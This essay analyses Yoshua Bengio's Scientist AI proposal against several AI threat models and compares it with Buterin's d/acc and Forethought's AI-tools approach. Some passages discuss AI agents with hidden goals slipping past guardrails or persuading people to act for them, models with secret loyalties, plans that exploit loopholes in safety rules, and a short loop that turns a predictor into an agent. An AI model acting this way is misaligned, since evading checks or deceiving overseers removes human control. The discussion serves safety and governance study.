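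One reply is that capabilities researchers need the Predictor less because they can test their ideas quickly. They can run small experiments quickly, but large training runs are expensive, and OpenAI lists computing power among the limits on its progress. A system that could forecast the result of a training run before anyone paid for it would be very valuable to a company trying to build more powerful models.

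Restricting access is more promising, as the last row of the table suggests. Bengio and colleagues propose narrow versions of Scientist AI that each know only one field of science. That might keep a chemistry tool from answering questions about viruses, but it would not separate alignment from capabilities, which are parts of the same field. The operator would instead have to judge individual questions. It could easily allow "does this code contain a back door?" and refuse "which network design will learn fastest?", but many questions would fall in between. A nonprofit such as LawZero could reserve the system for alignment teams more credibly than a company that also sells frontier models, but it could not stop capabilities researchers from using what those teams published.

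Some answers would also slow capabilities research. If the Predictor gave a high probability that a planned model would escape control, that estimate could help persuade a company or a government to wait. The most important answer of this kind would be that nobody can build a safe superintelligent agent. No increase in a would then let alignment research succeed, and people would have to rely on restraint. An AI agent with the goal of creating successors would have a reason to hide that answer, and so might a company whose future depended on building a superintelligent agent.

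## Is it worth building whatever one fears most from AI?

If an operator let only approved teams use Scientist AI, the system would be harder to misuse, but the operator would also hold a powerful tool that nobody else could use without its approval. The value of the project may therefore depend on which of these dangers one takes most seriously.

There are two ways to claim that it does not:

- **The strong version** is that Scientist AI lowers the risk under every threat model, meaning every account of how a catastrophe would come about. People could then agree to build it without agreeing on what to fear.
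- **The weak version** is that it lowers expected risk. It may make some catastrophes more likely, but the reductions outweigh the increases once people weigh each threat by its probability.

One counterexample would refute the strong version. The weak version is harder to refute, but it is also harder to use because it requires estimating every risk. Bengio and his co-authors do not make the strong claim, since they accept that preventing misuse will also require security measures and laws.

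### Five threats and three uses

| Threat | Research tool | Guardrail | Aid to designing safer AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals of their own | Helps where it replaces agents, harms if people use it to build them | Blocks harmful actions, but may encourage companies to release riskier agents | Helps if people ask about the dangers and heed the answers |
| Misuse | Helps defenders and attackers | Helps until somebody removes it | Could teach agents to refuse harmful orders, or to carry them out more reliably |
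| Concentration of power | Harms if one group controls it | Could keep a ruler's agents obedient | Could expose hidden loyalties, or give a ruler a dependable superintelligence |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Helps people notice the trend, but replaces more expert work | Does little, and makes it easier to hand over decisions | Makes AI a better substitute for people |
| Pandemics and other dangers unrelated to AI | Helps | Can screen out dangerous experiments | Helps later, if it leads to a safe superintelligence |

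#### Agents with goals of their own

Each of the three uses could reduce this risk, but companies would still build agents, and none of the uses would make those agents less capable. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying it is "almost certain" that some AIs will get past our defences if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment. An agent might also bypass the software by persuading a person to act for it.

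The benefits also depend on what people do with honest answers. In the comments on 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), a reader called Linch imagined Scientist AI estimating that a plan for aligning superintelligence had an 88.5 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Linch was optimistic about a world in which people could get such estimates and also held back the more dangerous approaches. Michael Dickens replied that most of the benefit would come from holding them back. Without that, he expected a few people to ask about the risk and stop, many others to ask only how to build a superintelligence, and some to build one despite knowing the risk, to get there before reckless people did.

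Still, this is the threat the design addresses most directly. Scientist AI should reduce it unless it helps reckless developers more than it helps careful ones.

#### Misuse

Faster science helps attackers as well as defenders, and which side gains more depends on the field and who has access. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail is more clearly protective. Bengio and colleagues argue that misuse can involve misalignment, as when a malicious user gets dangerous knowledge out of a model despite its safety training. A guardrail that estimated the likely harm and had not learned to please the user might block more of those requests.

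But the guardrail protects people only while the operator wants it there. Someone who wants AI to replace humanity could remove it or tell the system to fend for itself, as Bengio acknowledged in his interview with Wiblin. He considers that as dangerous as losing control by accident.

Research on safer agents could also help attackers. A criminal who uses an unreliable agent has to worry that it will ignore instructions or give the plan away. A training method that made agents obey their operators would remove that worry, unless it also taught them to refuse harmful orders.

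#### Concentration of power

In the same interview, Bengio said that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably even more likely than loss of control. The fascist regimes and the Soviet Union did not have AI to watch their populations, shape public opinion, find opponents and develop weapons. He thinks a regime with these tools would be much harder to remove. He ranks dictatorship as more likely partly because he now sees a technical way to avoid unintended loss of control.

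*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how officials in a government or an AI project could build up enough power to stage a coup if they alone could use AI with superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion and cyberattack.

An AI without goals offers no protection here, because the people in charge supply the goals. The Predictor might be especially useful to them, because it has to model people's beliefs and motives to explain what they write. It should therefore be good at estimating which officers would refuse an order or which gathering would turn into a protest. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any real pressure on the government.

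Better control over AI agents could make it easier for a government to abuse its power. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to the population they come from. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems under successful human control do not build their own power bases or defy authority out of conviction. A ruler who defined harm for a Scientist AI guardrail could make it block any action that helped the opposition.

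Scientist AI could also help spread power. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, which would make a model serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. The Predictor could estimate how likely it is that a model has a secret loyalty. Bengio hopes that middle powers such as Canada, Britain and Australia could catch up with the leading laboratories by specialising in safety. That would give governments more than one source of advanced AI.

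The hard part is deciding how widely to share the trained Predictor. Publishing it would prevent a monopoly but make it available to every attacker. Keeping it on one organisation's computers would have the opposite effects. Changing how many people have access can't reduce both dangers, so any solution has to involve who controls the system.

#### Gradual loss of human influence

Humanity could also lose control without a coup or a scheming AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, companies would have less reason to pay people, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens.

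Each decision along the way could be sensible. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept people in charge might fall behind its rivals. Every AI system might do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough.

A guardrail has the same limitation if it checks one action at a time. Replacing any one accountant with software harms almost nobody. The Predictor could estimate the combined effect of a million such decisions, but that estimate would not determine which of them the guardrail should block. Safer agents might even speed up the replacement of workers, since fear of mistakes is one reason companies still keep people in charge.

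Good advice could have a similar effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, while formally making the decisions themselves. An honest Predictor would deserve more trust than today's models, so people would be more tempted to follow its advice without thinking. The Predictor's lack of goals doesn't prevent this, because people can give up their influence to a system that never sought it.

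The Predictor would probably be most useful for measurement. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions it makes, and to find the point after which people could no longer regain their influence. These are questions about causes and probabilities, and the Predictor would have no stake in the answers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the decline would be so smooth. He criticises such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for leaving out organised resistance. People respond to what they believe is coming, so the expectation of powerful AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. On this view, a credible forecast of disempowerment could help prevent it by giving people a reason to resist, though it could also provoke such conflict.

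The disagreement depends on how much leverage people would still have. Strikes work because employers need workers, so AI that replaces workers would weaken them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken protest too. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, when warnings from a Predictor would also be most useful.

#### Pandemics and other dangers unrelated to AI

Faster science is close to a pure gain against natural pandemics, climate change and disease in general, because these threats involve no adversary who could use the same research. Engineered pandemics count as misuse instead. LawZero expects its system to help researchers in medicine and climate science.

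The size of the gain from Scientist AI depends on what people would use otherwise. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI has already advanced biology without agents, for example by predicting how proteins fold. Narrow tools like that could provide some of the benefit without a system whose knowledge also covers politics and weapons. AI agents can do scientific work too. The gain therefore includes only the discoveries that people would miss or make later using these alternatives.

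### Two people with different fears

The table lists too many harms for the strong version to hold without further safeguards. To see what the weak version implies, suppose, using invented numbers, that building Scientist AI would cut the risk of losing control to AI by a fifth and raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by a tenth. Suppose also that Maria thinks AI agents are likely to develop dangerous goals, and Tom thinks they probably won't.

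| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of loss of control without the project | 10% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophic misuse without the project | 5% | 5% |
| Change in loss-of-control risk | −2.0 points | −0.2 points |
| Change in misuse risk | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Total change | −1.5 points | +0.3 points |

Maria should support the project and Tom should oppose it, even though they agree about everything Scientist AI would do. They disagree only about how dangerous agents are without it. In general, if L is the risk of losing control and M is the risk of misuse, the project lowers the total when

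0.2 × L > 0.1 × M,

or when L is more than half of M. If the risk of misuse is 5 per cent, the dividing line is a 2.5 per cent risk of losing control.

Someone unsure whether Maria or Tom is right could still reach a verdict. If q is the probability that Maria is right, the expected reduction is 1.5q − 0.3(1 − q) percentage points, which is positive when q is more than one in six. A person could therefore think Tom is probably right and still favour the project, because the reduction if Maria is right is five times the increase if Tom is right. The best feature of the weak version is that it allows a decision under this uncertainty, since few people can be certain what goals future AI will have.

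The result also depends on the project's effects. If the project raised misuse risk by half instead of a tenth, misuse risk would rise by 2.5 points and Maria's total risk by 0.5 points.

Maria might also change her mind if she counted the risk of concentration of power. Suppose the project raised that risk by a tenth, and Maria, like Bengio, thought it more likely than loss of control. If she put it at 20 per cent, the project would add 2 points, turning her gain of 1.5 points into a loss of 0.5. She would break even at 15 per cent. So Bengio's ranking of the dangers doesn't automatically support his own project, and much depends on whether the people who run Scientist AI can keep it from concentrating power.

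The arithmetic assumes that all these catastrophes are equally bad and don't overlap. Anyone who thought a permanent dictatorship much better or much worse than the death of most people would have to weight the two differently.

### Does the case survive doubts about AI goals?

Tom might still have good reasons to support Scientist AI, since he can want AI to be accurate without believing that it schemes. Today's chatbots often flatter their users, and Bengio and colleagues cite the harm this can do when it confirms vulnerable people's dangerous beliefs. Doctors and engineers would benefit from a system that gave well-founded probabilities and flagged questions it couldn't answer.

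A guardrail would be useful to Tom too, even if he regards the year's incidents with AI agents as product failures, because it could block the next one. It only has to estimate whether an action will cause harm, and that harm could come from a software fault, a careless instruction or a malicious user as easily as from a hidden goal.

Bengio might also see Scientist AI as insurance against losing control of AI. He told Wiblin that even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, and that people who cannot agree on the danger should at least do enough to reduce the greatest risks. But the same caution would count against building Scientist AI if there were a 1 per cent chance that it would help somebody start a pandemic.

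On the other side, Scientist AI differs from other AI mostly because its designers fear AI that has goals. Because of that fear, they give up its memory between questions, its ability to learn from the results of its answers, and most of its ability to act. Someone without that fear would see only a research assistant that cannot run its own experiments. If Tom wanted honesty, he could instead ask companies to train agents to be more honest.

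The safety theorem would be of little use to him, since it deals with hidden goals in the Predictor and excludes misuse. He would hardly need the design aid either. The project would also no longer be differential technology development as its supporters mean it, because replacing agents would not remove a serious danger. Similarly, if carbon dioxide did not warm the planet, solar panels would still produce electricity, but there would have been much less reason to buy them when they were expensive.

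The first argument is stronger for the guardrail, and the second is stronger for the complete system. Tom could reasonably fund a good guardrail and research on making AI more accurate, but not a general Predictor built from scratch. According to 80,000 Hours, a version on the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars. He might expect that money to do more good if spent on vaccines and clean air. The case for the full proposal therefore depends on taking dangerous AI goals seriously, though the calculation above shows that one doesn't have to think them likely.

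### What would restore the strong version?

Safeguards would have to bring every harmful effect in the table down to zero or below. In the two-person example, preventing the rise in misuse would make the project worthwhile for both people, since Tom would then gain 0.2 points. In practice, safeguards would have to address misuse, concentration of power and gradual disempowerment together, and some remedies for one make another worse.

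Bengio's proposals are mostly about control. He described to Wiblin the simplest treaty he could imagine, in which countries that develop advanced AI make three promises:

1. They will develop it safely, perhaps with techniques like Scientist AI.
2. They will not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily.
3. They will share the benefits.

He would like the whole world to take part eventually but thinks a group of countries could start. A varied group is safer than a single company or government because one bad member is less able to seize control. Several countries could get around the access problem by jointly controlling a few well-guarded copies of the Predictor. Sensitive questions would need approval from more than one country, and every member could inspect the records. Few people would have direct access, but no single group could use the Predictor in secret.

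Davidson and colleagues suggest measures that would work within a country as well. They want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse and share their most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* called for licences for frontier AI like those for medicines and aircraft, along with compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy. LawZero would have to meet the same standard, which it could not do at present because nobody has measured the quantities in its safety theorem. It would also need a separate safety case to address misuse.

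None of this would stop gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue to support people. They also warn that these remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. People who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer needs them. Bengio's promise to share the benefits has this weakness unless citizens keep real power over how governments distribute those benefits.

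The politics of international safeguards are unpromising. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for such safeguards and said that no single company or country should hold the power of AI. The American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global governance (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Britain promised to make AI control central to its G20 presidency the following year, and China called for shared global governance (The News International, 2026, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*).

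In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, but within a year the plan had failed because neither side would leave the race first. Bengio (2026) recalls this precedent in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* and writes that he doesn't expect sufficient government regulation in time. He also wants more research on verification, so that countries that distrust each other could check whether the others were keeping their promises.

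Dickens thinks Scientist AI would be more promising if a global ban on superintelligence came first. Bengio and his co-authors hope that Scientist AI's safe benefits would themselves make it easier for countries to agree on rules. A smaller coalition could begin before there is a ban or agreed rules, but if the United States stayed out, the promise not to dominate others would not bind the country where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

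## How does it differ from defensive acceleration?

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, also aims to put protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, but its supporters would distrust a small group of governments that jointly controlled a powerful AI. The idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that technology has done far more good than harm and that delaying it is very harmful, but that the pursuit of profit doesn't automatically produce the technologies people most need.

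The "d" in d/acc can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of differential technology development that puts more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. That emphasis causes most of the differences between d/acc and Scientist AI.

### Why defence makes good government easier

In a world that favours defence, fewer people die and conflict destroys less. Buterin thinks such a world is also easier to govern well. Switzerland leaves much power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and he thinks it can do so partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, he expects either repeated catastrophes or a protector who takes permanent control.

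His other argument is that democratic groups are bad at dealing with harm. He saw this in Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that divides money between public projects according to how many people donate to each. When he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share, many people hated the idea. Even very democratic organisations often leave decisions about harm to a central board. Defensive technology reduces the need for these decisions. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers if computers are hard to break into, and less reason to pursue people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly.

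These are illustrations more than evidence, and Buterin accepts that places beyond a ruler's reach can fall to local oppressors instead. He divides defensive technology into four kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Physical defence | Satellite internet, which kept Ukraine connected during the war |
| Biological defence | Air filters that remove viruses from indoor air |
| Cyber defence | Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that someone is a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen |
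| Information defence | Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when people from across the political spectrum approve of them |

Cyber defence deals with attacks where people can easily agree on who the attacker is, such as theft from an online wallet, while information defence deals with disputes where they can't, such as whether a political claim is misleading.

### Liability and a soft pause

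The criticism Buterin found most convincing was that these defences might take half a century to build, while superintelligence might be only a few years away. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) responded with two policies for slowing dangerous AI.

The first is legal liability. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does and, if liable, would demand AI that follows their instructions closely. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to developers and to companies that offer AI as a service. A less familiar proposal is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. A company with a large data centre would then have a financial reason to secure it before an attack.

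Scientist AI would do fairly well under these rules, because a Predictor leaves the decision to act to its user. But liability would not deter a terrorist or apply to armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. At 90 per cent, a month's work would take ten months. In one version of this "soft pause", industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that stopped it from running unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The signatures would authorise either every machine or none, so no government could exempt its own army. Home computers would not need the chip.

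That rule would also shut down most of the hardware available for Scientist AI. A full-scale Predictor would probably need the same industrial machines as the agents it is meant to replace, so alignment researchers could lose it during the period set aside for making AI safe. An exemption would require approving particular machines, which the scheme is designed to prevent. Researchers could instead prepare a smaller Predictor to run on the remaining hardware.

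Buterin calls both policies stopgaps. He expects that anything possible on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop five years later, and he wants people to use the time to build defences.

### Products or a general predictor

The two programmes differ on four main points:

| | Scientist AI | d/acc |
|---|---|---|
| What people speed up | One general AI system that can answer questions on any subject | Many particular products, such as air filters and secure software |
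| Who controls it | A trusted operator, or several countries together | As many people as possible, often through open-source designs |
| What happens to agents meanwhile | It replaces some and checks the actions of others | People build AI tools instead where they can, and protect the world against the agents that remain |
| How people tell helpful from harmful | A guardrail estimates the harm from each answer or action | People judge whether a technology favours defence before they promote it |

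The last row reflects a basic difference in what each approach would build. Buterin wants tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying, such as air filters, which meet this standard whoever owns them. People have to judge a general Predictor one use at a time, but supporters of d/acc can often judge whether a tool favors defense when they choose what to build.

Even then the choice can be difficult. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that many countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive. A group could also kill people by withholding a vaccine, though nobody would call the vaccine an offensive technology. Buterin accepts that some cases will be unclear but thinks the principle is still useful, just as people value freedom while disagreeing about what it requires.

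Nielsen's larger worry is that people may discover "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and devastating technologies. He finds d/acc very sensible if none exist, but if some do, he considers it a good start that leaves open how to avoid discovering them.

#### What to do about agents

The two programmes agree more about agents. Buterin wants people to build AI as a tool for now and avoid highly autonomous agents. In 2023 he praised the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI system into separate parts for interpreting the world, making plans and carrying them out, with people giving feedback in between. Scientist AI has a similar split, in which the Predictor interprets the evidence and people or a scaffold decide what to do.

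The two approaches also differ in what would come later. Bengio and his co-authors want to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. Buterin doubts that people could keep giving orders to one. He compares it to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could probably talk the child into signing a document granting freedom. He would rather merge people with machines, first through brain–computer interfaces and perhaps eventually by running human minds on computers.

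The comparison applies less well to a Predictor, because the adult wants to be free, while consequence invariance is supposed to ensure that training never rewards the Predictor for persuading anyone. The comparison would apply fully to a superintelligent agent that researchers later built with the Predictor's help.

Buterin proposes a defence against each route by which agents that already exist could cause a catastrophe. Cyber defence would stop an AI from taking over computers, biological defence would stop it from spreading a disease, and information defence would make manipulating people harder. He made a similar argument in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence kills most or all of humanity. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* objects that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people have thought of.

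This is a serious objection to relying on defences alone. Scientist AI would intervene earlier by checking an agent's plans, though an unfamiliar plan might get past the guardrail too. Using both would help most if they had different weaknesses. If each independently missed one attack in ten, one in a hundred would get past both. A capable agent would look for attacks that both miss, so the real figure would probably be higher.

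### Who should hold the Predictor?

Buterin complains that too many plans to save the world "involve giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". In November 2026 he applied this criticism to AI companies. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), a proposal that people who think their AI company is reckless should resign and warn the public. Alexander wanted to keep open a "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies build powerful AI first, pause to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

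Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this is equivalent to an openly nationalistic race, since both rely on the good side getting there first, though he has only medium confidence in his views on the subject. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he also warned that several laboratories might follow Plan C at once, see one another as dangerous and start an arms race.

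Bengio agrees with Buterin about the companies, and has told people who prioritise safety to leave them. But Scientist AI would face part of the same criticism if a single organisation ran it, because everyone else would have to trust the people who decided which questions it could answer.

Buterin's evidence that the public shares this distrust is weak. In 2023 he ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or give one group a ten-year monopoly. A majority chose delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. Nielsen points out that people who follow a founder of Ethereum are likely to already oppose central control.

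#### The trouble with publishing it

Publishing the Predictor would prevent a monopoly, but it would also give up the guardrail and the operator's control over who can ask what. An air filter has no guardrail to remove, so publishing its design doesn't create this problem. Openness suits most of the products on Buterin's list much better than it suits a general Predictor.

It would also spread control less widely than it seems. Nielsen notes that in principle he can rewrite his open-source web browser but in practice has to accept what its developers give him. Similarly, most people could not afford to run a very large Predictor, let alone modify it.

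Buterin also does not think that many competing AIs would automatically keep one another in check. Ethereum's developers tried to stop any one program from running too much of the network, and he says it took deliberate effort to reduce the leading program's share from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent. He expects a balance between superintelligent AIs to be even less stable because the strongest could improve itself and pull ahead.

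#### Sharing control without sharing copies

Buterin's recent proposals overlap with Bengio's plan for a group of countries to control advanced AI together. Buterin proposes cross-border oversight, cryptographic checks and public access to models. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also favours splitting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. If different organisations held different parts, none could run the model alone.

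This could make the Predictor harder to abuse without publishing it. Suppose there are five possible holders, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misusing it:

| Arrangement | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|
| One holder has the only copy | 10% |
| Each of the five has a full copy | 41% |
| Any three of the five must agree before it runs | 0.9% |

If five holders each have a full copy, one bad holder is enough for misuse, and the chance that all five behave well is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If three holders must agree, misuse requires at least three bad ones. Adding holders can therefore make misuse more or less likely, depending on whether each can act alone.

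The numbers are invented, and independence is an optimistic assumption. Five allied governments might all approve the same abuse, and an attacker might steal all the parts. The holders would need different interests, much as Buterin wants at least one of the bodies that sign for a soft pause to have no military ties.

Joint control would satisfy only part of d/acc, because most people still could not use the Predictor freely or study how it works. The operators could partly make up for this by publishing the scaffold's code, the rules for refusing questions, and any answers that an attacker could do little harm with.

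### Who would pay for defence?

Safety is often a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so companies tend to produce too little of it. Buterin recognises that profit alone will not lead to the right technologies, but Nielsen asks exactly how the market should change. His example is the Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit, because companies would then have more reason to prepare for the next pandemic.

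Buterin hoped that d/acc would appeal to developers by giving them useful and profitable things to build. Nielsen considers this mainly an appeal to their values. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* similarly objects that d/acc depends on its supporters continuing to approve of the right technologies for generations, even though incentives often shape what a culture values.

Buterin's 2025 proposals address some of this. Liability would give equipment owners a reason to pay for security. For open-source projects that can't charge their users, he recommends new ways of distributing money, such as quadratic funding, which sets a project's funding target by adding up the square roots of all its donations and squaring the total. If 100 people give $1 each, the target is (100 × √1)² = $10,000, whereas a single $100 donation gives a target of (√100)² = $100. Projects with wide support therefore receive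 more, as far as the available money allows.

Buterin concedes that quadratic funding can become a popularity contest, in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. In his newer method, deep funding, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models estimate the answers to the remaining questions, and the method gives the most weight to the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers. A Predictor could be good at making these estimates, and d/acc's supporters would not have to trust it completely because other models would compete with it.

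These methods are ways to divide money, but someone still has to provide it. A cryptocurrency windfall in 2021 paid for Balvi, a fund that supports much of the pandemic research Buterin describes. Kevin Owocki, a d/acc supporter, acknowledged in *The d/acc Ecosystem* (2026) that the programme still had a funding problem. Nielsen's criticism therefore still applies, except where liability would make companies pay for their own protection. Scientist AI has the same funding problem, since people would benefit from a safer alternative to agents even if they gave LawZero nothing.

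### Choosing applications first

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes a third position. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt recommend speeding up particular AI applications that would help humanity survive. Some, such as forecasting tools, would improve people's understanding of the world. Others would help rivals negotiate and keep agreements. A third group would address specific dangers, for example by automating alignment research.

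Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's approach doesn't require a new kind of AI. Developers could collect the data a useful application needs, build scaffolds around existing models and give the application more computing power. Even a small speed-up could matter if it meant a protective application arrived before the danger it addresses.

This resembles d/acc in choosing particular products, but the products are all uses of AI and need not be decentralised. It has an advantage over Scientist AI because people can start with existing models, but the applications inherit those models' faults. A negotiation assistant built on a model with hidden goals might quietly favour one side, and a forecasting tool built on a sycophantic model might tell ministers what they wanted to hear.

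The approaches can work together. Developers could build a forecasting tool on a current model and replace that model with a Predictor if one became available. By then they would have the data, the users and a record of which forecasts had proved useful. This would be a sensible way to prepare for Scientist AI, because most of the work would be worthwhile even if nobody finished the Predictor.

### One pandemic under three programmes

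Buterin imagines a new airborne virus starting to spread in 2042. Monitoring of waste water and social media has already helped stop two earlier threats. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, now give a 60 per cent chance of at least 10,000 cases. A day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine in ordinary medical facilities should follow within weeks. Meanwhile, most people rely on filtered air, wear a mask if a tester finds the virus, and stay at home if they test positive.

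In his story, 60 per cent of people following this advice is enough to end the outbreak. Suppose that each infected person would otherwise infect three others. Air filters halve this to 1.5. If people who follow the advice infect 70 per cent fewer others, the average becomes

1.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.87,

and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters the average would be 1.74, and it would keep growing. The filters make the difference in this example, and they start working before anyone knows that the virus exists.

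Forethought's approach would add AI applications to this system. One might search genetic data from wastewater for unfamiliar sequences, and another might help governments agree on how to share vaccines. Developers could build both now, and neither would need to be open to everyone. Experts would have to check the results, especially if the underlying model tended to invent evidence.

Scientist AI could help people understand the virus. Buterin criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid-19 was airborne. A Predictor might have given airborne transmission a high probability much earlier and suggested an experiment to test it, so that governments could have improved ventilation sooner. It could also estimate which parts of the virus a vaccine should target, though companies would still have to test and manufacture the vaccine. If somebody had designed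 the virus, they might have used a Predictor too.

Buterin would also worry about relying on one official source. If every health ministry used the same Predictor and it wrongly predicted that the virus spread mainly by touch, they would all make the same mistake. Ministries could reduce this risk by comparing its estimates with those of prediction markets and independent experts, and by publishing its reasoning. A country preparing for the next pandemic should still install air filters first, which would help even if the Predictor was wrong or nobody had built it.

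## Do better world models make agents easier to build?

Unlike better air filters, a better Predictor might help people build AI agents. An agent chooses its actions according to what it expects them to cause, and Bengio and his co-authors want the Predictor to be very good at estimating the effects of actions. Progress on Scientist AI could therefore advance the dangerous technology along with the protective one.

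Somebody could convert the Predictor into an agent directly, or agent developers could borrow the research behind it. Demand for agents could also be so strong that the people who build a tool turn it into an agent themselves.

### Turning answers into actions

A short program can turn the Predictor directly into an agent. The program queries the Predictor for the probability that each available action will achieve a goal, carries out the most promising one, adds the result to the next query and repeats. Bengio and colleagues described this loop in 2025 and acknowledged that a user could create it by accident as well as on purpose. The Predictor's lack of memory doesn't prevent this, because the program can keep a record of events and include it in every query.

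Today's agents already have this structure. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes them as fixed language models connected to a computer by software called a harness. A developer could replace the language model with a Predictor and keep much of the harness. People can also run the loop themselves, without a harness. If a company's managers always follow the top-rated recommendation, report what happened and ask again, the company and the Predictor together form a slow agent.

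Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with 10 options at each step. A program that chooses one step at a time needs 10 × 20 = 200 queries. Comparing all 10²⁰ complete plans would take more than 3,000 years at a billion plans per second.

The cheap method can miss a good plan that starts badly. Suppose option A gives a 40 per cent chance of success whatever the program does next. Option B gives a 95 per cent chance if the program follows it with one particular step, but only 5 per cent with any of the other nine. If the Predictor assumes that the program will pick the next step at random, it estimates B's chance of success at

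(0.95 + 9 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.14,

so the program chooses A. If it assumes the best next step, B's chance rises to 95 per cent, but the Predictor then has to work out which step is best. In other words, it has to do part of the planning itself.

A program can also search more widely without checking every plan. It could keep the 100 most promising partial plans at each step and extend each of them in all 10 ways. That would take 10 + 100 + 18 × 1,000 = 18,110 queries, which is easily manageable if each query takes little compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent only needs a plan that is good enough, not the best one.

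A crude agent is therefore easy to build, but a good long-range planner needs either more search or a Predictor that can predict a step's long-term consequences. As the Predictor improves, the same 200 queries will produce a better agent.

Such an agent could be dangerous even if nobody trained it on rewards. Bengio and colleagues warn that choosing the plans most likely to succeed might have much the same effect as maximising a reward. If a goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules, the most promising plan may exploit a loophole in them.

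### Agents that plan inside a model

Agent developers have worked on learned world models for years. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan or practise. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, mastered Go, chess, shogi and many Atari games without being given the rules. Its model predicted only what planning required, such as the likely reward and the value of a position.

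The Dreamer series, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in the same year, trains agents on sequences of events that a world model generates. Dreamer 4, released in 2025, learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft entirely from recordings, without practising in the game. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, is a closer parallel to converting a Predictor. Researchers first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video to predict missing parts of the footage. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it the effects of a robot's movements. It could then control robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, picking up and placing objects by planning towards a picture of the desired result. The tasks were simple, but a model trained almost entirely by passive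 prediction needed only a small amount of extra data to become useful for action.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that choosing actions with Scientist AI would be closer to model-based reinforcement learning than to methods that learn by constant interaction. The system could learn from records of any agent's actions, or from observing the world.

Scientist AI might also solve two problems that hold these agents back. The first is that planning inside a model still works best where the rules are known in advance. Scientist AI is meant to learn the rules of the world.

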